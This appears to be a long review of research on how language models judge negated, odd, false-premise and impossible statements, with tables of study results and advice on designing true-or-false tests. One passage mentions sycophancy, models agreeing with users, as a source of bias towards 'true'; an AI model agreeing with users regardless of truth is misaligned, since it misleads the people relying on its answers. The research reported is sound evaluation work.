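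Each model received every item in two formats. In the first, it answered a yes-or-no question, such as "Do lions live in the ocean?" In the second, it had to write a short factual sentence using keywords, such as "lion, located at, ocean". If the item was false, a correct sentence needed "not" or an equivalent. A program scored the sentences by looking for such words, and its scores agreed with human judgements in 95 of 100 cases. The models saw either two or ten worked examples first, half of them negative.

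| Model | Yes-or-no, 2 examples | Yes-or-no, 10 examples | Writing, 2 examples | Writing, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 81.0% | 80.8% | 15.9% | 28.2% |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 81.7% | 81.8% | 38.0% | 68.8% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 86.1% | 84.7% | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 81.3% | 79.5% | 58.1% | 73.6% |
| ChatGPT | 82.0% | 85.7% | 69.8% | 78.4% |

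The table gives accuracy on the false items only. On the true ones, the same models wrote correct sentences 89% to 98% of the time. So a model could often answer "no" when asked whether lions live in the ocean and then write that they do, which Chen and colleagues call a belief conflict. The original GPT-3 was an exception. With ten examples, it wrote negative sentences so often that it got 79.8% of the false items right but only 30.9% of the true ones.

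To see whether co-occurrence played a part, Chen and colleagues counted how often each item's keywords appeared together in about 1.7 million sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of everyday facts. They sorted the items into five groups by this count. The three best models at the time did worst at writing about false items, and best at writing about true ones, when the keywords appeared together most often. For example, "worm" and "bird" often appear together, and one of the models wrote that worms can eat birds.

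This result is better evidence for a shortcut than Kang and Choi's link between accuracy and pair counts, because models learning a fact better when they see it more often can't easily explain it. Many of the sentences that contain both "worm" and "bird" describe birds eating worms. More exposure to them should make it easier to reject the claim that worms eat birds, but the models wrote that claim more often.

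The evidence is limited because only 126 of the 2,000 false items were in the top group, and the counts didn't come from the models' own training text. Some labels were also wrong or debatable. One item counted a horse as a bird, and another counted it as false that a person wants to eat alone, so "Some people desire to eat alone" was scored as an error. More importantly for the choice of format, Chen and colleagues ran the co-occurrence test only on the writing task, so we don't know whether the yes-or-no answers also got worse for frequent pairs. Those answers were wrong on roughly a fifth of the false items, which is enough errors for the same pattern to be possible.

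Co-occurrence was probably not the only cause of the false sentences. Most sentences in ordinary text are positive, so a model trained to imitate text tends to leave out "not" whatever the keywords are. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of negative examples in the prompt, InstructGPT wrote more correct sentences about false items and fewer correct sentences about true ones. Its yes-or-no answers hardly changed unless the examples were all positive or all negative. Asking for reasoning first had a similar effect. With two examples and a short deduction before each sentence, Codex's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on false items and fell from 96.6% to 86.9% on true ones.

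InstructGPT lost only about four points when it had to answer yes or no from keywords instead of a question, so the keywords themselves weren't the problem. When it had to write a sentence from the question, it did nearly as well as on the yes-or-no task. Chen and colleagues suggest that training text contains many questions followed by replies such as "No, lions do not live in the ocean", which would give the model a pattern to copy. They found that about 85% of its sentences began with "yes" or "no" when it had seen no examples. But with the ten examples used in the comparison, fewer than 4% did, so the model wasn't simply answering the question first.

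### Later tests of the two formats

Newer models still have trouble producing a word that goes against an association. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, with a negation in one sentence of each pair. The models chose the right word for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is close to chance for two options. A typical error was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

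In at least 95% of the pairs, adding "not" shifted the odds towards the right answer, though not always far enough to make it the model's choice. Zhou and colleagues then switched off attention in the later layers, so those layers could no longer bring in information from earlier words. Accuracy on the negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%, although the researchers picked the best layer for each model after seeing the scores. They concluded that the later layers add a shortcut, based on features such as co-occurrence, that overrides a correct answer formed earlier. A model can therefore choose the wrong word even when it has the information to choose the right one.

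Commercial models also have this problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary questions, then negated the ones each model had answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Models did this more often when they had been more confident in the original answer, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. However, people rarely ask such questions, and a model may treat the "not" as a slip. Yoon and colleagues traced the errors to a failure to suppress the original answer. A model could have learned that answer as a fact rather than as a word pair.

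Neither study gave the models the same items as true-or-false statements. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) came closer in *RankAlign*, which compared how models score candidate answers when generating them and when judging them. They found large mismatches in question answering and in tests of word meaning. Models can also be inconsistent when they only generate answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) found that models may give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in an account of his life. So when a model judges a fact correctly but writes it wrongly, word association is only one possible reason.

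True-or-false questions aren't reliably easier or harder than multiple-choice questions. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history test, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 96.5% on multiple-choice questions and 58.7% on true-or-false ones, but the formats didn't differ significantly across all the models. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports averages of about 94% for multiple choice and 87.5% for true or false, and notes that a single restrictive word can reverse the answer to a true-or-false question. Exams like these usually put different questions in each format, so the gaps may reflect the questions rather than the format.

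Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* by putting the same problems into several formats. The problems tested reasoning rather than factual knowledge. In one set, the models had to combine details from a short story.

| Model | Short answer | True-or-false, "true" is correct | True-or-false, "false" is correct |
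|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 67.7% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 16.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 36.3% | 99.3% | 19.0% |

GPT-3.5 answered "false" to most items and Gemma answered "true" to most, whatever the right answer was. GPT-4o's two true-or-false scores differ by 29 points, but their average would not show this, because it is 82.3%, the same as the model's short-answer score. A preference for "true" can also come from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links sycophancy to the acceptance of false statements.

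The true-or-false format replaces a bias towards associated words with a possible bias towards one label. Scoring true and false statements separately reveals this bias. This is especially important for odd statements, since a model may label them "false" just because they are odd.

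## Questions that nobody has written about

In a 2013 award lecture, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed making up strange questions that a program couldn't answer by searching text. His best-known example is "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" A steeplechase is a horse race over hedges and ditches, and probably nobody had written about a crocodile running in one. In the published version, *On our best behaviour*, Levesque (2014) argued that people answer the question by thinking it through. A crocodile has short legs and the hedges are high, so it couldn't get over them.

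In 2013, search engines did badly on questions that nobody had written about. The New Yorker's *Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?* reported that year that Google responded to "Can an alligator run the hundred-metre hurdles?" with information about the Florida Gators' track and field team. This looks like a word-association mistake, since text that mentions both gators and hurdles is probably most often about that team.

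But Levesque saw that a program could get the crocodile question right without thinking. It could search for crocodiles in steeplechases, find nothing and answer "no". This rule, called the closed-world assumption, treats whatever is not on record as false. It works well for a railway timetable, because a train that isn't listed doesn't run. It gives the right answer about crocodiles for a bad reason, and Levesque noted that it would give the wrong answer about gazelles.

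The question also became a weaker test once he had published it. His paper contains the answer, and later models may have read it.

### Wording that gives no hint

Levesque's remedy was to ask questions whose wording doesn't favour either answer. He had already developed a test of this kind with Davis and Morgenstern. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) describes pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The three named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

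The program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to identify what the pronoun refers to. It can't answer "no", and a program that always picks the trophy is right half the time. Word association shouldn't help much either, because "big" and "small" appear in similar contexts.

Such a test only works if the writer chooses the words carefully. Levesque and his colleagues rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since a program could ignore most of the sentence and check whether "pregnant" appears more often near "women" or near "pills". They also rejected a sentence about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast. Both vehicles can go fast, but "racecar" is much more strongly associated with speed, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

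*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) describes how systems built on language models, after further training on similar problems, passed 90% accuracy by 2019, less than a decade after the test was introduced. The schemas were meant to require thinking, though some researchers warned from the start that they might be less robust than intended. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* reports that recent models do well on standard tests of what pronouns and names refer to, but often fail when the conditions change slightly. So even though the schemas' wording blocks the simplest forms of word association, a high score doesn't show that a model can resolve such references in general.

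Winograd schemas don't solve the problem for true-or-false tests, because they ask for a choice between two readings of a sentence. In a true-or-false test, "false" is a sensible guess about an odd statement. For example, a claim that a randomly chosen animal could compete in a randomly chosen sport will usually be false. Test writers who make up strange statements will probably also produce mostly false ones unless they take care not to. Oddness then becomes a new shortcut, which is how the scorer that used only word associations could reach 90% when nine in ten statements were false.

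### Valid arguments with false conclusions

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) show how a model can confuse two properties that usually go together. They tested ten models on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not any of them is true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false.

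The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related words, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had conclusions that are true in the real world, which they called plausible, and half had false ones. They told the models to judge only whether the conclusion followed. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B, when they answered immediately and when they reasoned step by step first.

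| Argument | Conclusion | 32B, immediate | 32B, reasoning | 7B, immediate | 7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% | 28.7% | 71.3% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 93.3% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.1% | 98.0% |

When they answered immediately, both models did much worse if the truth of the conclusion pointed to the wrong answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured this with a quantity they called the content effect:

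content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid arguments with true conclusions − accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions) + (accuracy on invalid arguments with false conclusions − accuracy on invalid arguments with true conclusions)]

A value of 0 means the conclusion's truth made no difference on average, and 1 means it fully determined the answers. For the 32B model's immediate answers, the two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, which gives a content effect of about 0.35. Across all ten models, the effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 for immediate answers and from about zero to 0.15 after reasoning.

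To find out why this happens, the researchers looked at each model's activations just before it answered. They averaged the activations for arguments that the model classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. The result is a direction in activation space that points from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" the same way, using single statements.

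In two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues examined closely, the truth and validity directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had a similarity of only about 0.1 with a direction for whether one category includes another, and a slightly negative similarity with a direction for harmlessness. The researchers then added the truth direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model judged validity. In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than three-quarters of the judgements when done at the right layer. This is good evidence that the models use partly the same internal signal for "true" and "valid".

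The shared signal can't be the whole explanation, because the content effect was much smaller when the models reasoned first, even though the directions were about as similar. The researchers suggest that the overlap comes from training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises, but they didn't test this.

This result may not apply to odd sentences, because "implausible" here means false, and the models were judging logic rather than facts. But the conditions that may have caused the confusion could easily apply to oddness too. If strange claims in training text are usually false, a model may learn to treat strangeness as a sign of falsehood.

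### Rejecting true statements

In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on claims about grammar and found a bias towards the answer "false". They took 235 true statements from specialist articles. One was that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia, combine with an absolutive subject. The false version changed "absolutive" to "ergative", a different grammatical case. Few texts discuss claims like these, so they are close to Levesque's unwritten facts.

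In an earlier test by the same researchers and a colleague, GPT-5.2 rejected 87% of the false statements (its specificity) and accepted only 52% of the true ones (its recall). Its overall accuracy was 75%. Because there were two false statements for every true one, a program that always answered "false" would have scored 67%.

Catalán Gris and Gerdes repeated the test with equal numbers of true and false statements. Specificity was 92% and recall was still 52%. When they made the false statements by inserting "not" or a similar word, specificity was 89% and recall was about 52%.

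They also checked whether the wording gave away the answers. They trained several simple classifiers to separate true from false statements using their words or numerical summaries of the sentences, and none scored above about 51%. But the check used only 88 statements, which is very little to train on. Classifiers can also only find cues that differ between true and false statements. If GPT-5.2 rejected true and false statements alike because they were all oddly technical, the classifiers couldn't detect it.

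Other results suggest that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the rejections. When GPT-5.2 judged the statements in lists of ten, it accepted 69% of the true ones and rejected 81% of the false ones. The facts were the same but the instructions also differed somewhat, so the change in format or instructions must have made the model more likely to answer "true".

In another version, GPT-5.2 had to choose the more accurate of two statements, one true and one false, and was right about 80% of the time. If it had followed its separate verdicts when they differed and guessed when they were the same, it would have been right in (52% + 92%) / 2 = 72% of cases. So the model seems to have had somewhat more information than its separate verdicts showed, but not enough to account for most of the true statements it rejected. Catalán Gris and Gerdes conclude that caution matters more than lack of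 knowledge, which seems plausible, but these results don't fully establish it.

The same imbalance appears in other models. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied programs that check a question's premises before answering it. They asked models separately whether each premise was true. One set of premises came from questions about cancer and another from general questions built from a database of facts.

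| Answers from | Statements | False ones rejected | True ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that always answers "false" | Any | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Grammar, one at a time | 92% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | Grammar, in lists of ten | 81% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General premises | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cancer premises | 93% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | Cancer premises | 97% | 22% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Cancer premises | 100% | 17% |

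On the cancer questions, the two small models did little better than the program that always answers "false". Wang and colleagues concluded that models reject premises that they can't verify, which is close to the closed-world rule. Web search hardly helped Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning lowered the share of true cancer premises it accepted from 33% to 22%, whereas reasoning had reduced the bias in the syllogism study.

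Wang and colleagues estimated from 100 real chatbot questions that only about 13% contain a false premise. When they weighted their results to match that rate, simply answering the question worked better than any of the checking methods they tried, which a test made up mostly of false premises would hide.

### Answering questions about tigers' eggs

When a question assumes something false, models often make the opposite mistake and answer as if it were true. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied questions such as "How many eyes does the sun have?", to which an earlier model had answered "one". When the researchers asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, it answered that they are, but when they asked it directly whether tigers lay eggs, it answered no.

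Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. Their evidence was a small pilot, and every premise in it was false, so a model that answered "no" to every direct question would have got them all right. One model added that tigers are mammals, which does suggest real knowledge. Another model, MACAW, said that tigers do lay eggs, so missing knowledge was probably part of its problem.

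FalseQA is a collection of 2,365 questions with false premises. Twenty people wrote the questions and changed each one as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, they changed a request to name some software developed by Edison by replacing "Edison" with "Bill Gates". The pairing keeps a model from recognising false premises by the writers' style, but a model could still use word association, because "Bill Gates" appears near "software" far more often than "Edison" does.

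Before further training, the 11-billion-parameter version of MACAW objected to about 9% of the false premises. After training on 1,187 pairs, it told questions with false premises from those without them with 87% accuracy, but it labelled about 13% of ordinary science questions as tricky. That share fell to 1.4% when Hu and colleagues mixed ordinary questions into the training, with almost no loss of accuracy on FalseQA.

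Results from text-davinci-002, an older version of InstructGPT, show why the true-premise questions matter. Given no examples, it labelled 98.5% of the false-premise questions as tricky, but its accuracy on the full set of pairs was only 53.2%, so it must also have labelled about 92% of the true-premise questions as tricky. With four pairs of examples, its accuracy rose to 75.8%.

More recent work supports the idea that a model can register a problem without acting on it. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) gave 11 models mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. A simple measure of the models' activations before they answered separated these questions from similar answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.94, yet the models often answered anyway. Strengthening or weakening this signal in four of the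 models often changed whether they pointed out the problem. But a formal error in mathematics differs from a false belief about tigers, and Du and Hu used FalseQA only as a side test.

### How models from 2025 and 2026 do

In 2023, Hu and colleagues found that ChatGPT already handled their questions well. Newer tests use harder premises, and models still accept many of them.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly a question took a claim for granted, on a scale from 0 to 4. On false claims, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 79% at level 0 to 30% at level 4 with a medium amount of reasoning, and from 73% to 16% without reasoning. Qwen 3 8B fell from 80% to 55% with reasoning and from 75% to 37% without it. These drops are stronger evidence than the tiger example that models fail to use what they know, because so many of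 the errors depend on how the question presents a claim.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on many kinds of questions with no definite answer, including some with false premises. It found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer.

Larger commercial models have trouble with false technical premises too. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) includes 350 questions about quantum computing with false premises. One such premise is that Shor's algorithm, best known for factoring whole numbers, solves all NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems. GPT-5.2 Pro handled 64.9% of these questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 65.7%, compared with 81.4% and 79.7% on open-ended questions about the same field. The two sets contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap. OpenAI and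 Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Results also vary a lot between small models. According to *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, at least 42 percentage points more than any similar model in the comparison. It refused only 0.7% of ordinary questions.

These models accept false premises in questions, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reject true statements when they have to check them. So models don't simply treat everything odd as false. They seem more likely to doubt a claim when asked to judge it than when a question assumes it. In a true-or-false test of odd statements, models have to judge each claim, so the test's designer needs to watch mainly for true statements that the model rejects.

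### Including odd statements that are true

The remedy is to include true statements that are as odd as the false ones. "A crocodile could not run a steeplechase" is true and unusual, but it adds the word "not", which models often handle badly. "A gazelle could run a steeplechase" avoids the negation, but it has the same flaw as the racecar sentence, because gazelles are strongly associated with running. A reversible comparison, like the one between the lighthouse and the violin, works better, for example "A gazelle has longer legs than a crocodile."

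The test should also include ordinary statements, so that the designer can see what oddness changes. The syllogism study used the same kind of design when it combined valid and invalid arguments with true and false conclusions. Its formula can be adapted to measure the effect of oddness:

oddness effect = ½ × [(accuracy on ordinary true statements − accuracy on odd true statements) + (accuracy on odd false statements − accuracy on ordinary false statements)]

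Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of ordinary true statements, 55% of odd true ones, 90% of ordinary false ones and 96% of odd false ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 84%. Oddness reduces the share of statements it labels true by 40 percentage points for true statements and 6 for false ones, so the average oddness effect is 23 points. If all the odd statements in the test were false, the model would score 96% on them and seem to handle odd claims better than ordinary ones.

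## Impossible events and merely unlikely ones

A hotel guest is unlikely to discover the cure for a disease, but a postage stamp or a medication can't possibly do so. A model that relied on knowledge of the world should give the sentence about the guest a higher probability than either of the others. Researchers have tested this by comparing the probabilities that base models give to such sentences. The models do well when the possible sentence contains the words that usually go together, and badly when the impossible one does.

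### Laptops that buy teachers

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, first posted in 2022, Carina Kauf, Anna Ivanova and their colleagues swapped the nouns in plausible sentences, turning "The teacher bought the laptop" into "The laptop bought the teacher". In 128 pairs like this one, the swapped version is usually impossible. In another 129 pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", both nouns refer to people or animals, so the swapped version is unlikely but possible.

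People rated each sentence from 1 (completely implausible) to 7 (completely plausible), and the researchers averaged at least 18 ratings per sentence. A model passed a pair if it gave the plausible version the higher probability. BERT and RoBERTa fill gaps rather than continue text, so the researchers used a score comparable to probability for them. People passed if their average rating was higher for the plausible version.

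| | Impossible (laptop buys teacher) | Unlikely (boy tutors nanny) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| Word-association program | 90% | 49% |

The perfect human score slightly overstates how well people do at this, because the researchers excluded anyone who didn't rate the plausible laptop-type sentences at least a point above the swapped ones.

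A plain table of word pairs can't distinguish the two versions, since they contain the same words. But the program in the last row also recorded which words tend to go together in which grammatical role. In ordinary text, people are often the subject of "bought" and laptops hardly ever are, and such associations were enough for 90% of the impossible events. Swapping the nouns therefore blocks only the crudest form of the shortcut. On the unlikely events, the program did no better than guessing, so the language models must have used something more there.

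The gap between the two columns may not be due only to the unlikely events being harder to judge. On ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people's scores for the two versions differed by 0.78 for the laptop-type pairs and only 0.38 for the nanny-type pairs. But the researchers also had 38 pairs like "The cop is arresting the criminal", where the swapped version is possible and the ratings still differed by 0.76. People got all of these right, while the models averaged 85%, compared with their 96% for impossible events. On 395 pairs such as an actor winning an award or a battle, people scored 99% and the models 89%. The researchers suggest that reporting bias may be one cause, since it makes unlikely events common in text but not impossible ones.

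Some of the models' errors were defensible. In one case, the "correct" answer was that an orderly assisted a dentist, but people also found the reverse more plausible. Other errors were not defensible, such as when four of the five models preferred "The trainee taught the craftsman" to "The craftsman taught the trainee", although people clearly disagreed.

Comparing sentences in pairs also hides how little a sentence's probability depends on plausibility. Each model's scores for the two versions of a sentence were correlated (0.57 to 0.95), because both versions contain the same common or rare words. People's ratings showed no such pattern. When the researchers replaced the words with near synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", people's ratings barely changed (a correlation of 0.90 with the original ratings), but the models' scores changed a lot (0.27 to 0.56). So we can't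 treat every sentence below some probability cutoff as implausible.

Plausibility can have little effect on the probabilities of newer models too. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested ambiguous Turkish sentences like "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either the bodyguard or the model could have run away, but the model is more likely to have done so. Plausibility strongly influenced the choices of 86 Turkish speakers, but the probabilities from three language models, including one with 30 billion parameters, shifted weakly, inconsistently or in the wrong direction.

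### A parking ticket from a brake

In the teacher and nanny pairs, the better sentence always describes a typical event. A model could pass by preferring typical events, without distinguishing possible events from impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares impossible events with possible but unlikely ones.

Jones and others ran a similar test in 2022. In one of its stories, a woman forgets her pillow on a camping trip and, as a replacement, fills an old sweater with either leaves, which is odd but would work, or water, which wouldn't. GPT-3 gave the workable options a higher probability on average, while BERT and RoBERTa didn't do so consistently. But both options were, by design, equally related to the rest of the text, so word association could neither help nor mislead a model.

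Michaelov and colleagues let it do both. Their English sentences came from an experiment on human reading and differed only in the last word. For "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …", there were five endings:

- "doctor": possible, typical and related to the context
- "patient": possible, unlikely and related
- "guest": possible, unlikely and unrelated
- "medication": impossible and related
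- "stamp": impossible and unrelated

The typicality scores were people's plausibility ratings. The relatedness scores came from latent semantic analysis, which treats words as similar if they appear in similar documents, so "related" here means roughly "associated".

The hardest comparison is between a possible word that is unrelated to the rest of the sentence and an impossible word that is related to it. An example is "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" compared with the same sentence ending in "by the brake". An explorer is a person and could write a parking ticket, while a brake couldn't. But "brake" is much more closely associated with "car" and "parking", partly because "parking brake" is the name of a car part.

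The two sentences are identical up to the last word, so only the probabilities of that word and the full stop matter. Suppose a model gives "brake" a probability of 0.00004 and the full stop after it 0.5, for a product of 0.00002. If it gives "explorer" 0.000005 and the full stop 0.8, the product is 0.000004. The impossible sentence is then five times as probable, and the model fails the pair. The full stop matters because "by the brake" could begin a longer phrase, such as "by the brake inspector". If the model gives a high probability to words that continue the phrase, it will give the full stop a low probability.

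Each English comparison used 154 pairs, and each Mandarin comparison used 57. The Mandarin sentences varied the verb instead, so that a student solved, hung up, baffled or restrained a math problem. The paper's text reports 35 base models, but its appendix lists 40. These have 135 million to 14 billion parameters and come from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The table gives the average accuracy of those 40 models in English, and of the 25 also trained on Mandarin, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

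| Better sentence | Worse sentence | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (doctor) | Impossible, unrelated (stamp) | 99% (95–100) | 92% (78–98) |
| Typical (doctor) | Impossible, related (medication) | 93% (86–98) | 81% (66–90) |
| Typical (doctor) | Unlikely, unrelated (guest) | 98% (94–100) | not tested |
| Typical (doctor) | Unlikely, related (patient) | 83% (70–90) | not tested |
| Unlikely, related (patient) | Impossible, unrelated (stamp) | 95% (87–99) | not tested |
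| Unlikely, related (patient) | Impossible, related (medication) | 75% (69–79) | not tested |
| Unlikely, unrelated (guest) | Impossible, unrelated (stamp) | 78% (68–85) | 55% (47–69) |
| Unlikely, unrelated (guest) | Impossible, related (medication) | 32% (17–43) | 34% (22–50) |

The last four rows compare an unlikely event with an impossible one, and only the relatedness of the words changes. When both words were related, or neither was, the models got about three-quarters of the English pairs right, so they have some preference for possible events that relatedness doesn't explain. Accuracy rose to 95% when only the possible word was related and fell to 32% when only the impossible one was.

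No model reached 50% on the guest-and-medication pairs in English. Gemma 2 9B did worst, at 17%, even though it got every doctor-and-stamp pair right. In Mandarin, one model scored 50% and the rest scored lower. The Mandarin models also scored 55%, close to guessing, when neither verb was related, so they may have relied even more on association when they did well.

### More training and larger models

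Some of the larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family, so Michaelov and colleagues repeated the English tests on Pythia, a set of models whose developers released many snapshots from training. These snapshots let researchers follow one model as it learns. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. Each training step covers about 2 million tokens.

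| Training steps | Doctor over medication | Patient over stamp | Guest over stamp | Guest over medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 43% | 46% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 67% | 51% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 76% | 90% | 72% | 37% |
| 4,000 | 86% | 94% | 81% | 35% |
| 8,000 | 88% | 95% | 77% | 25% |
| 143,000 | 92% | 95% | 74% | 29% |

With training, the model learned to prefer doctors to medications and guests to stamps, but it became worse than an untrained model at preferring guests to medications. Size didn't help either, as the ten fully trained Pythia models scored between 25% and 38% on this last comparison. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, scored 30%, and the largest scored 29%. The highest score at any stage was 50.3%, from an untrained model.

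Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the problem won't disappear as developers train models on more data, and may get worse. Their results support this for the model sizes they tested, but the best current models are far larger, and their developers also train them in other ways.

### What makes the shortcut visible

Implausible test sentences lowered the models' scores. Replacing the doctor with a guest reduced accuracy against the stamp from 99% to 78%. We couldn't tell from that drop alone whether the models were using a shortcut or had just learned less about unusual events. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50% by chance, so missing knowledge can account for any score between 50% and 100%.

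A lack of knowledge can't account for 32% accuracy. To do worse than guessing, a model needs a cue that regularly points to the wrong answer. The models also had some of the knowledge they needed, since they usually preferred guests to stamps and patients to medications in the other comparisons.

Models can also use the shortcut on implausible sentences. A patient is very unlikely to discover a cure, but the models preferred the patient to the stamp 95% of the time. A designer who used only such pairs might conclude that models understand strange events nearly perfectly, when the related word was helping them. To expose the shortcut, a test needs some items in which the association favours the wrong answer. Reversing the association in those items then shows how much difference it makes.

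### Reasons for caution

Relatedness may not be the only cue that favored the wrong answer. Word frequency cancels out in the teacher and laptop pairs, but "explorer" and "brake" are different words, and a model may assign one a higher probability just because it is more common. Michaelov and colleagues checked this by fitting a statistical model to all the English results. The statistical model used the relatedness, typicality and frequency of both words to predict whether a language model would pass a pair.

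All six quantities improved the predictions, so relatedness matters even after allowing for frequency, but frequency improved them more. The test statistics for the possible and the impossible word were 394 and 303 for frequency, 176 and 198 for relatedness, and 129 and 127 for typicality. Some of the fall to 32% is therefore probably due to word frequency, and the published accuracies don't separate its effect from that of relatedness.

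The sets are small enough for luck to affect the scores. A model that guesses will often score 4 points above or below 50% on 154 pairs, and nearly 7 points above or below on 57. The English average of 32% is well outside that range, but a single model's score of 43% is not clearly worse than guessing, and neither are many of the individual Mandarin scores. The models' results also aren't independent evidence, because the models were trained on similar text and given the same test.

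The impossible sentences all give a lifeless thing a role that needs a living one, or the reverse. The results might differ for events that break the laws of physics or arithmetic, such as getting 12 heads from 10 coin tosses. Some of the impossible sentences might also make sense as figures of speech. In the English experiment, people had rated the impossible sentences as clearly less plausible than the possible ones, but the Mandarin sentences had no such check.

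The biggest doubt is whether sentence probability measures possibility. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" isn't true or false until we know which disease it refers to, and the models only had to predict text, not judge whether the event was possible. Related words occur together more often, so a model that gives "medication" a high probability near "disease" is doing what its training rewards. If neither of two sentences ever appears in ordinary text, there is no strong reason for a good predictor to rank them by possibility.

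People predict related words too. In a 2012 experiment by Metusalem and others, people read about a visit to an art museum that ended with waiting in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". Hardly anyone would offer "painting" or "toothbrush" as the next word, but readers processed "painting" more easily than "toothbrush". In *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, Michaelov and Bergen (2022) asked whether prediction alone could produce this effect. They found that language models also gave the related but absurd words a higher probability than the unrelated ones.

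A model's probabilities are more like a reader's quick expectations than a considered rating on a seven-point scale. Kauf, Ivanova and their colleagues make a similar point and suggest reading times as a fairer comparison. People can briefly expect "painting" and still know that nobody waits in one. Sentence probabilities can't show whether models also have a more considered judgement.

### Plausibility inside the model

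In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for that judgement in the models' activations, using four categories instead of three. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow is improbable, with fire is impossible, and with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense in any world. They classify brakes that write parking tickets as inconceivable, whereas Michaelov and colleagues call them impossible.

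The researchers found directions in the activations by subtraction, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for truth and validity. Each direction was the average difference in activations at the final full stop between the more plausible and the less plausible sentence in pairs from two categories. For a new pair, the method picks the sentence whose activations lie further along the direction as the more plausible one. The researchers calculated the directions from one collection of sentences and tested them on three others, including the sentences Michaelov and colleagues used.

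In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did. They also worked reliably on the hardest pairs, such as scientific research funded by a traveler or by a microscope, where sentence probability was "systematically misled". In smaller models, sentence probability sometimes did better.

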